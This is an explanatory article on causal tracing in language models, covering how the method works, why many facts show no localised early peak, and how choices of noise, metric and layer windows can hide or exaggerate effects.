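# When causal tracing finds no localised effect for a fact in a language model

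## What does causal tracing measure, and what does it usually find?

Causal tracing tests which internal states of a language model matter when it completes a factual sentence. A researcher damages the part of the input that names the subject, so that the model loses the right answer, then puts the undamaged internal states back one at a time to see which ones restore it. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over a thousand facts, the states with the largest effects were concentrated in two places. One was the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, which became the standard account of where a model looks up a fact.

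Many individual facts don't follow the usual pattern. Their traces are weak everywhere, spread across much of the network, or strongest at a different word. Interpreting such a trace requires knowing what causal tracing measures, which takes some background on how language models work.

### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In Meng and colleagues' example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" has seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The Space Needle is an observation tower in Seattle, and a model that learned this in training should give "Seattle" a high probability as the next token. A fact in this literature consists of a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (standing in the downtown of) and an object (Seattle).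 The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the object is the correct answer.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each transformer layer has two working parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens: it reads the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it and adds something to the current one. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small two-step neural network) processes one token's vector alone and adds its own result. So for token i at layer l,

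h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the hidden state, a is what the attention layer adds and m is what the MLP layer adds.

Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the state at layer 15 contains whatever layers 0 to 14 added at that token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state at "le", the last piece of the subject's name, can hold facts about the Space Needle, but it cannot depend on which of them the prompt will ask for, because "is in downtown" comes later. The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state of the last token, "downtown", so anything it retrieves at "le" has to reach "downtown" through attention before it can affect the output.

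Before anyone ran a causal trace, researchers had reason to suspect that MLP layers store facts. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer works like a table of keys and values, in which the first matrix responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and the second outputs a vector associated with that pattern. On this view, "Space Needle" could be a key, and facts about the Space Needle could be its value.

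### The three runs

Causal tracing looks for a fact inside a model by changing hidden states and measuring the effect on the output. This tests whether the model uses the information in a state, whereas a classifier trained to predict "Seattle" from a hidden state may detect information that the model never uses. Causal tracing compares three passes through the model.

In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt as it stands, notes the probability of "Seattle", and saves every hidden state.

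In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the four subject tokens (The, Space, Need, le) before the first layer, then runs the model as usual. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The probability of "Seattle" should drop. Although the intact words "is in downtown" still indicate that a city name comes next, the model has little information about which city.

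In the restored run, the subject is as noisy as before, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at a single token and layer with the one saved from the clean run. All later computation proceeds without further interference. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that one clean state was enough to recover the answer despite the noise. Repeating this for each of seven tokens at each of 48 layers gives 336 restored runs for one prompt, and the grid of results is the trace.

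Three quantities summarise it. Write P for the probability of the correct answer in each run:

Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Normalised indirect effect = indirect effect ÷ total effect

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much of that loss restoring one state recovers. These names come from mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics that measures how much of a cause's influence passes through a given intermediate variable. Judea Pearl gave indirect effects a workable definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first published in 2001, and Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2020 to study gender bias.

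In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show a trace for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.600 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599, and the normalised indirect effect would be 0.599 ÷ 0.922, or about 65%. A value of 100% would mean full recovery of the clean-run probability.

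Each percentage measures the effect of restoring one state on its own, so the percentages are not shares of a fact. The states at layers 14 and 15 of the same token carry largely the same information, so restoring either may recover 65%, and the effects across a whole grid can add up to far more than 100%.

Normalising also changes how much each fact counts in an average. In a plain average of indirect effects, a fact that the model answers with 90% probability can contribute many times more than one it answers with 10%. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) normalise each fact separately, which puts them all on the same scale. They also cap the values at plus and minus 100%, because dividing by a very small total effect can produce extremely large numbers. The 2022 averages are not normalised, so they give more weight to the facts with the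 most probability to lose.

### What Meng and colleagues found

The 2022 experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL "knows". Meng and colleagues had the model continue fact templates from their CounterFact dataset and kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They used the text up to the object as the prompt. This standard of knowledge is fairly generous, so the correct answer had a mean probability of only 27.0% in the clean run. Adding noise to the subject cut this to 8.47%, averaged over ten random draws per prompt. The reported average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

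The largest average indirect effect away from the end of the prompt was at the early site, the last token of the subject in layer 15 (counting from 0). Restoring that one hidden state recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of what the noise had removed. There was also a late site in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected. The model computes its prediction from the last token's final state, so restoring that state recovers the clean prediction in full by construction, and restoring states just below it is bound to work well too. The method does not guarantee such a large effect at the early site, which is in the middle of the network and several words before the answer.

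But a hidden state includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so a peak at layer 15 does not show that layer 15 caused the effect, or whether MLP or attention did. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output at a time had almost no effect, so they restored runs of ten neighbouring layers together, which also affects how sharp a trace looks. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the score by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by up to 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect. Restoring its strongest run, centred on layer 32, raised the score to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted baseline.

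These averages hide some variation. When the researchers picked the best single state at the last subject token for each fact, instead of the best layer overall, the mean score was 19.5%, a gain of about 11 points compared with 8.7 for the best common layer. Picking the best run of MLP layers for each fact raised the mean to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Some of the increase comes from selection, since the maximum of many noisy measurements is biased upward, and some presumably reflects facts that peak at different depths.

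### The frozen-MLP experiment

The most informative part of the 2022 study on the role of the MLP layers is a variation on the restored run. Restoring a clean hidden state at "le" in a low layer, such as layer 5, may help because that state already contains the fact, or because it contains only a clean representation of the name, which higher MLP layers then use to retrieve the fact. The ordinary trace looks the same in both cases.

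To separate the two, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP layers' outputs at that token in the corrupted run. They then restored the clean hidden state as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token to the recorded values. Information from the clean state could still reach higher layers and other tokens, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at its own token.

With the MLP outputs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way produced no such gap. This suggests that a clean state low in the network helps only because MLP layers above it turn the subject's name into facts about the subject, and that this conversion has already happened by the upper layers. This is better evidence than the 6.6 against 1.6 comparison, because it concerns what the MLP layers do with a clean input,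 not just how much their outputs correlate with success when pasted in. However, the experiment disables the MLP layers at the token together, so it shows that they matter as a group but not how much each one contributes.

### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes a subject and puts out properties that the model has memorised about it. The outputs accumulate over the middle layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token, where it shapes the answer. They call this the localised factual association hypothesis, and it places factual associations along three dimensions:

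- in the MLP layers;
- at specific middle layers;
- at the processing of the subject's last token.

They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. Earlier work by Sumu Zhao and colleagues had found that changing the order of transformer layers has very little effect on a model's behaviour, so perhaps no middle layer has a special role.

The hypothesis predicts a peak at the last subject token, and a clear peak at an earlier word of the name counts against it. It allows the peak to fall at any layer within the middle range. Because outputs accumulate across layers, even the original account requires only that one layer could hold a fact, and it leaves open how many layers a given fact actually uses.

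A trace shows where information about the subject passes through the model's hidden states, the temporary values computed during a single run, on its way to the answer. The storage hypothesis is about weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind, so concluding that the nearby weights contain the fact also requires a further argument. Meng and colleagues recognised this and offered a second line of evidence by editing the weights of a middle MLP layer and checking whether the model's answers changed.

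### Restoration tests and removal tests

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal states from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Causal tracing is a restoration test, in which the researcher puts a clean state into a corrupted run to check whether that state is enough to recover the answer. In a removal test, the researcher instead puts a damaged state into a clean run to check whether the answer is lost.

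Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to recover the answer, while damaging a state in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the answer needs two components working together, restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but damaging either one destroys the answer. A flat trace therefore shows only that no single state among those tested was sufficient, and some of them may still be necessary. A clear peak is also limited evidence, because a clean state at layer 15 already reflects clean computation in all the layers below. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which restoring the last component recovers the behaviour, and the trace doesn't reveal the earlier components even though they are necessary.

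They also point out that patching detects only what differs between the two runs. In causal tracing, that is the identity of the subject. The parts of the model that represent "a city comes next" receive the same intact words in both runs, so they may be essential to answering "Seattle" and still show no effect in the trace.

### How the result has held up

Meng and colleagues (2022) found average traces in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) similar to those in GPT-2 XL, though the first few attention layers at the last subject token mattered more in these two models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the restoration experiment with 100 facts per model. They again found a prominent role for early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, but not in Qwen models.

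*PRISM Edit* (2026), a study of facts that change over time, still cites the peak at the subject's last token in early MLP layers as the established result. Researchers have also applied the method to masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) corrupts the subject by masking it, since these models are trained on masked text, and places the lookup in early MLP layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps the Gaussian noise and reports an early and a late site in all four models it covers. Its evidence is stronger than a trace alone because a removal test, which switched off MLP layers, pointed to the same region.

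*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recomputed the average indirect effects with the settings that Meng and colleagues recommend and found a less stable pattern than the original study described. The MLP layers had their strongest effect at layers 30 to 35, after the attention peak near layer 25. This order differs from the 2022 account, in which MLP layers retrieve the fact before attention carries it onwards.

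## What do traces without a localised effect look like?

A trace can be drawn as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, where brighter cells mark larger indirect effects. In a textbook trace, the early site is a bright patch in the middle layers of the last subject token's row, and the late site is a bright patch in the upper layers of the bottom row. The early patch is usually several layers wide because a token's states at neighbouring layers overlap so much.

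The late site appears by construction, even when nothing else in the grid has an effect, so we learn little from it about where a fact is located. The early site does vary between facts, and it can be missing in several ways.

### Flat and diffuse traces

In a flat trace, no state outside the late site recovers much of the lost probability. Meng and colleagues show an example in an appendix of individual cases from their 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at the last subject token has only a weak effect, and no other token in the subject's name has a dominant effect. They present the trace as representative of cases that don't fit the usual pattern, but don't explain it. The appendix also includes a trace for a low-confidence prediction that someone plays the piano, in which no run of MLP layers within the name has a decisive effect.

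There is no accepted cut-off for a "weak" effect, and raw probabilities can mislead. If noise lowers the probability of an answer from 4% to 1%, full recovery adds only 3 points. That is small next to the 92 points lost on the Space Needle prompt, but the normalised indirect effect would be 100%. A trace is meaningfully flat only if its effects are small compared with the drop in probability the noise caused. Heat maps can also exaggerate weak effects, because a map whose colours are scaled to its own largest value will show a bright patch even if that value is tiny.

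A diffuse trace has small effects in many places. For instance, restoring any one of several subject tokens might recover 5% or 10% of the loss, or a weak effect might extend across most of the network's depth. The total can be large even though no single cell stands out. Hase and colleagues repeated their main analysis on a subset of facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, which implies that other facts in their sample had wider traces.

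Flat and diffuse traces are easy to confuse by eye, and the boundary between them depends on how much random variation the measurement contains. Suppose a grid shows effects of about 3% in half its cells. If repeating the experiment with new noise produces effects in the same cells, the trace is diffuse, but if the cells change each time, the trace is flat and the pattern comes from the noise.

### Displaced traces and peaks that move

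A displaced trace has a clear peak, but not where the standard account predicts. Meng and colleagues traced a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died and found that the decisive token was "Madame", while the last token of her name had little effect. In company and product names, "Mitsubishi" and "Windows" likewise mattered more than the words after them. A peak can also appear at an unexpected depth, in very early or fairly late layers.

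A researcher who checks only the last subject token will record a displaced trace as flat. The value there can even be negative, as in the Mitsubishi case. A negative indirect effect means that restoring the clean state made the correct answer less likely than in the corrupted run. This shouldn't count as the absence of an effect, but it doesn't support the idea that the state supplies the answer.

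Summary statistics can also hide displacement. Hase and colleagues reduce each grid to one curve by taking the highest effect at any token for each layer. This suits their question about layers, but a peak at "Windows" and a peak at the last word of "Windows Media Player" can produce the same curve.

Some peaks are clear in each trace but change position when the experiment is repeated. One source of change is the random noise. Meng and colleagues repeat each prompt with ten draws, and an average over the draws doesn't show how far the peak moved between them. Another is the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring where models hold facts and how to edit them, reports the layer that causal tracing picks out for the location of the Eiffel Tower:

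| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Other facts and rewordings showed similar patterns, though a reworded prompt about the Space Needle stayed at layer 14.

The first and third Eiffel Tower prompts begin with the same three words. Since later words cannot affect earlier states, the clean hidden states for the name are identical in both. If the peak was within the name both times, its move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the later words use those states or from the noise, not from a difference in what the model had retrieved about the tower by then. The move may also exaggerate how much the trace changed, because when several layers have almost the same effect, a slight change can shift the maximum by four layers. *KnowledgeDebugger*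 concludes only that causal tracing may not be suitable for locating a fact to a single layer.

Removal tests can give unstable locations as well. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model OLMo2-7B answers when asked for the date or the year. They switched off attention or MLP layers at one token, five neighbouring layers at a time. Standard causal tracing would be awkward here because a prompt such as "Current year:" names no subject to corrupt. They used four wordings of the prompt, each in ten versions with different worked examples in front.

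The important tokens and layers were fairly consistent within each wording but changed between wordings, and no pattern held for all four. Anyone who had tested only one wording would have reported a reasonably stable location. The most influential position was often the first token of the text, even when that token had nothing to do with time. Van Adrichem and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of models to direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is. The instability was also specific to the question. When the same model had to choose a verb tense after a phrase such as "In 1960 there", the effects centred on the year.

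### How an average can show a peak that many facts lack

The standard picture of an early site comes from averages, which can look the same for very different collections of facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 out of 1,000 facts have an indirect effect of 30 points at layer 15 of the last subject token, and the other 700 have no effect at any subject token. The average there is 9 points, close to the 8.7 that Meng and colleagues report. The plot shows one clean peak, just as it would if each of the 1,000 facts had an effect of 9 points there.

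Confidence intervals don't show which of these is true. Meng and colleagues publish 95% intervals for their averages, and these intervals confirm that the early site stands out from its surroundings. But they describe only uncertainty about the mean. In the invented example, the interval would run from about 8.1 to 9.9 points, well above zero, even though 70% of the facts have no early site.

Averaging can also make effects look more spread out than they are. If ten facts each have a sharp peak, but at ten different consecutive layers, their average is a low plateau ten layers wide. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds that the average peaks in masked diffusion models are weaker and more diffuse, and concludes that recall in these models is more distributed. That may be right, but sharp peaks at different depths for different facts could produce the same average,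 so distinguishing the two explanations requires looking at the individual traces.

The 2022 results contain one clue about how much facts differ. Choosing the best layer for each fact raised the average probability of the correct answer to 19.5%, more than any fixed layer did. The size of the difference is unclear because Meng and colleagues give two figures for the best fixed layer. Their main text reports a gain of 8.7 points over the baseline, which implies a probability of about 17.2%, but their appendix gives 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 points.

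The 8.7 figure is probably the better one, because the 15.0% may have been repeated by mistake. The appendix gives the same 15.0% for restoring runs of MLP layers, where it agrees with the main text's gain of 6.6 points. If 8.7 is correct, choosing the layer separately for each fact adds about 2.3 points.

That is only weak evidence that facts peak at different layers, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates the measured effect. A fairer test would use half of the noise draws to choose the best layer for each fact and the other half to measure that layer's effect.

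### The re-run by Niu and colleagues

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues reran the experiment on GPT-2 XL and looked at individual traces as well as averages. They report that many factual traces lack the expected division of labour between early MLP layers and late attention layers. A trace can lack this division and still have a strong peak at the last subject token, so their finding doesn't show that many facts have flat traces.

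Niu and colleagues take their example from the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, who include the trace in a set of typical cases because the MLP layers at the last token of a person's name are decisive. Niu and colleagues use it as a counterexample because the MLP layers also have an effect at the late site. The trace shows both effects, but the two groups disagree about what a trace must show to count as typical, and neither sets a numerical standard.

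When Niu and colleagues averaged over many facts, they saw the separation between MLP and attention layers. They also saw a weaker MLP effect at the late site, so they call the pattern less stable and say their example is not a negligible anomaly. The late effect counts against a strict division of labour, but it doesn't show how common the exceptions are. A weak average effect could come from a small contribution in most facts or a large one in a few.

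Traces for grammar departed further from the two-site pattern. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "those lucky guys", the early MLP site and late attention site did not persist. For agreement between subject and verb, the order was reversed, with the MLP peak at layers 30 to 35 coming after the attention peak. This reversal did not appear in the average for facts. These results suggest that the two-site pattern isn't a general feature of how GPT-2 XL completes sentences, but they are little help in estimating how often facts depart from it.

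### How often do facts lack a peak?

No study appears to have counted how many traces lack a localised effect. Meng and colleagues show five plots of individual traces that fit their pattern and five that don't, but they chose them as illustrations, and four of the atypical ones come from just two sentences. Niu and colleagues write that there are "many" such traces and show one example. Hase and colleagues plot the peak layers of 652 facts in GPT-J, but even a flat trace has a highest value somewhere, so we can't tell from the plot how many peaks were negligible.

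The published averages don't narrow the answer much. In the 2022 sample, noise lowered the answer's probability by about 18.5 points on average, and restoring the best state at the last subject token brought back about 11 points, or 60% of the loss. Every fact could have recovered roughly 60%, or some could have recovered completely and the rest not at all. In the second case, the facts that recovered would account for 60% of the total loss, but they could still be a minority, because confident answers have the most probability to lose.

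The base rate of missing peaks is therefore unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to set a cut-off for the normalised indirect effect before looking at the traces, and repeat the noise draws enough times to separate small effects from chance. They would also need to search every subject token, so that displaced peaks don't count as missing. Even then, the rate would apply only to the model and prompts tested. The 2022 sample contained only facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and a sample chosen by a stricter or looser standard of knowledge could give a different rate.

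## Can the measurement hide an effect that is there?

A trace can be flat because of how the researcher set up the experiment. The researcher chooses how to corrupt the subject tokens, how to score the answer, how many layers to restore together and how many times to repeat the measurement. Each choice can make a real effect look too small to notice. Some can also exaggerate an effect, so a sharper trace isn't necessarily more accurate.

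Most of the evidence comes from comparing averages under different settings. None of the studies took facts with flat traces and measured them again under other settings. The studies therefore show that the settings affect the results, but not how many flat traces the settings explain.

### Noise that is too weak

If the noise is too weak, enough information about the subject survives for the model to give nearly the same answer as before, so restoring a state can recover almost nothing. The trace will then be flat no matter where the model retrieves the fact.

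When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation instead of their usual three, the average total effect became very small and the indirect effects of individual states were hard to make out. The shape of the noise mattered less. Uniform noise within three standard deviations and Gaussian noise matched to the mean and covariance of real token vectors both damaged the answer enough for tracing, though the effects were smaller than with the standard setting.

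Heimersheim and Nanda write that the method is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that a model can still produce the right answer if the noise is only slightly below the 2022 setting. They give no figures for this.

A noise level that suits one model can be wrong for another, because token vectors differ in scale between models. Meng and colleagues used 0.03 for GPT-NeoX and 0.025 for GPT-J to match the size of each model's vectors. Even then, the average total effect can be large when the noise barely affects the answers for some subjects. If the probability of an answer falls only from 40% to 38%, the corruption has failed for that prompt, and the trace can't show where the fact is.

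Some researchers remove such prompts in advance. For *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), Lu, Modarressi and colleagues traced CounterFact facts in two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLP networks. They kept a fact only if the correct answer and a chosen wrong answer were each a single token and the clean and corrupted runs differed enough. To find 256 usable facts, they went through 390 candidates for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B. These figures combine all the filters, so they don't show how often facts were rejected because the corruption was too weak.

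Changing the noise level can also change which components look important. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The set of components they identified shifted as the noise grew, and the results were least consistent at around 0.2. Their tasks involved grammar, names and dates, not factual recall, so the 0.2 figure doesn't carry over to causal traces of facts. The result is still a reason to trace a fact at several noise levels before calling its trace flat.

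### Dividing by a small total effect

Normalising might seem to solve the problem of weak noise, since recovering most of a tiny loss still gives a high percentage. The trouble is that the division magnifies measurement error as well. If the measured probability in the restored run is slightly off, then

error in the normalised indirect effect = error in P(restored) ÷ total effect

With the 2022 average total effect of 18.6 percentage points, an error of half a point moves the ratio by about 3 percentage points. With a total effect of 1 point, the same error moves it by 50 points, enough to create or erase a peak. An error in the corrupted run's probability is worse, because that probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the true total effect is close to zero, a small error can reverse its sign, making a helpful state appear harmful.

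In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found this problem in a related measurement. They studied circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that seem to carry out a task. They divided each circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and used the ratio's distance from 1 as an error score. For one type of grammatical sentence in GPT-2 small, most examples had low scores, but one reached about 20.

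The extreme scores tended to occur when the full model's effect was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model instead tended to be larger when the full model's effect was larger. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores came from the normalisation, and that the circuits had not failed.

Capping the values, as Saynova and colleagues do, doesn't make them reliable for individual facts, because a value capped at 100% may still be mostly error. It is safer to set a minimum total effect and record any fact below it as unmeasured.

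### Noise or another subject

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by swapping in another real subject. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", and the model should answer "Rome". They then restore a hidden state from the clean run and check whether this brings back "Paris". The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their hidden states line up.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping with Gaussian noise on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Each prompt in a pair served as both the clean and the corrupted prompt. They restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers together at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapping. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the swapping peak across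 the window sizes they tried, and the gap appeared with both of their main metrics.

So a fact with a visible MLP peak under noise could have no visible peak under swapping. This comparison covers only MLP outputs, so it doesn't show that traces of whole hidden states would weaken as much.

Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When Zhang and Nanda traced arithmetic in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. They suspect that noise pushes the model away from the kind of input it was trained on, so that its internal mechanisms stop working normally, but they don't claim that the noise peak for facts is an illusion.

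Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for this tentative, and it comes from a different task in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, copy the correct name to the output. In clean runs, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the heads behaved as usual but attended to the other name. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the heads' attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

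Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of earlier heads that steer the name-copying heads. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name under swapping (104%), but only 49% of it under noise. The restored information was the same, but under noise the name-copying heads did not return to their normal attention pattern. This is a fairly direct example of corruption hiding an effect.

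But it can't be the whole explanation for facts, because noise gave the higher peak there. One possible reason is that the two kinds of corruption remove different information. The Colosseum is also a famous landmark, so swapping it in keeps the general type of subject, while noise removes both the type and the identity. A state restored under noise can therefore help by bringing back the type as well as the identity. Another possible reason is that swapping creates a strong competing answer, "Rome", which the restored state has to outweigh. Zhang and Nanda's comparison doesn't separate these possibilities.

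Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing an internal value can delete information the model needs, but can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Their method limits spoofing by replacing a component's value with the constant that does the least damage across the task. They compared this constant with the usual replacements on the same name-completion task. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as setting the value to zero and 17.7% as much as using a value from another random prompt.

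Li and Janson's results suggest that much of the damage in ordinary removal tests comes from introducing misleading information into the model. In causal tracing, the subject states that remain corrupted could similarly counteract the one clean state and make its effect look smaller. Li and Janson also report that their method identifies the components involved in factual recall better than earlier methods.

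The choice of which words to corrupt can also hide an effect. In the name-completion task, Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three main name-copying heads when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three under most settings when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John". A factual prompt can have the same problem if it contains other clues to the answer. In "The French landmark the Eiffel Tower is in", adding noise to the tower's name leaves "French" intact, and the model may be able to answer mostly from that word.

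Corrupting more than the subject does not necessarily hide the early site. When Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject, the effects were somewhat smaller but remained concentrated at the subject's last token.

Both Zhang and Nanda (2023) and Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swapping in a different subject over adding noise, where a suitable replacement exists. But a poor replacement can produce an empty trace. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Louvre, which is also in Paris, would leave the correct answer unchanged, so there would be nothing to restore.

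### Probability and logits

Scoring restored runs by probability can make partial recovery look smaller than it is. To see why, we need to look at how a model produces probabilities. It first gives every token a raw score, called a logit. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each one by the total:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Each layer adds to the hidden state, and the effects of these additions on the logits roughly sum. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider logits a more natural unit than probabilities for measuring what a component contributes. They also point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely the answer already was.

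A common alternative to probability is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. If these are the only two candidates and the logit difference is d, the correct answer has probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose d is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The probability falls from 98.2% to 1.8%, a total effect of 96.4 points. If restoring one state closes a fifth of the 8-logit gap, d rises by 1.6 to −2.4. The probability rises to only 8.3%, a gain of 6.5 points, or about 7% of what the noise removed.

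| Share of logit gap restored | Logit difference | Probability of correct answer | Share of lost probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4.0 | 1.8% | 0% |
| 20% | −2.4 | 8.3% | 7% |
| 40% | −0.8 | 31.0% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 69.0% | 70% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 91.7% | 93% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 98.2% | 100% |

If five states each contribute a fifth of the logit gap, restoring them one at a time gives five effects of only 7% in probability, and a researcher might well call the trace flat. In logits, each effect would be 20% and the trace would be clearly diffuse. Above the halfway point, probability exaggerates effects instead, so a state that restores 80% of the logit gap shows an effect of 93%. Because probability understates weak effects and overstates strong ones, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it produces overly sharp plots.

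The distortion is milder when the noise does less damage. If a prompt matched the 2022 averages (27.0% clean and 8.47% corrupted) and all the wrong answers were treated as a single competitor, closing a fifth of the logit gap would recover about 13% of the lost probability. This still understates the effect, but by less than in the example above.

The metric can also change which token looks most important. On their factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 in probability but 0.77 in logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total under logit difference. With swapping, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. A standard trace may therefore understate some of the weak effects at other words.

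A score that counts only whether the model's top answer is correct can hide even more. Lu and colleagues restored the contribution of one small MLP in Qwen3 at the last token of the prompt, for 128 facts. The logit difference rose by 0.463 on average, and the correct answer became more probable in 67.2% of cases. But the correct answer never became the model's top answer, so this kind of score would have shown no effect.

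Probability can also hide negative effects when the corruption works very well. If the correct answer's probability is already down to 0.1%, a harmful state can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a state with a strong negative effect is indistinguishable from one that does nothing.

Logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and Gaussian noise doesn't supply an obvious one. Zhang and Nanda used the answer for the paired subject, and Lu and colleagues used the false answer that CounterFact provides for each fact. The score can also rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a change that damages the model indiscriminately can cause this, since the corrupted model often gives a wrong answer high probability.

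Looking at the two logits separately is useful. In the Qwen3 result, 0.394 of the 0.463 gain came from a higher logit for the correct answer and only 0.069 from a lower logit for the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most.

### Restoring several layers together

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over many layers, so they restored ten layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. A flat trace for single MLP layers is therefore the normal result in GPT-2 XL, even for facts with a strong early site in their hidden states.

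Using a window of ten layers makes an effect easier to detect but harder to locate. If only layer 17 mattered, every window that included it would show the effect, so the plot would have a plateau from layer 12 to layer 21. The window also covers 21% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers but 36% of GPT-J's 28, which complicates comparisons between the two.

A window can also make a peak higher than its individual layers would suggest. Zhang and Nanda tested this by restoring each MLP layer separately and adding up the effects of neighbouring layers. They compared this sum with the effect of restoring the same number of layers together, using noise and probability as in the 2022 study. The peaks from joint restoration were higher:

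| Layers in window | Joint peak relative to summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

Across the other combinations of metric, corruption and window size, the peak from joint patching was typically at least 20% higher. Patching single layers gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda conclude that patching windows of layers tends to amplify weak localisation.

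Two reasons have been suggested for why restoring several layers together recovers more than the sum of their separate effects. Restoring a run of layers may stop corrupted information from passing through that part of the network, which restoring one layer can't do. Several layers may also perform a step together that none can perform alone. Some of the difference probably comes from measuring effects in probability. In the two-candidate example, if five states each closed a fifth of the logit gap, their separate effects would add up to 34%, but restoring them together would recover 100%. Using probability can't explain the whole difference, because the finding of at least 20% also covers logit difference.

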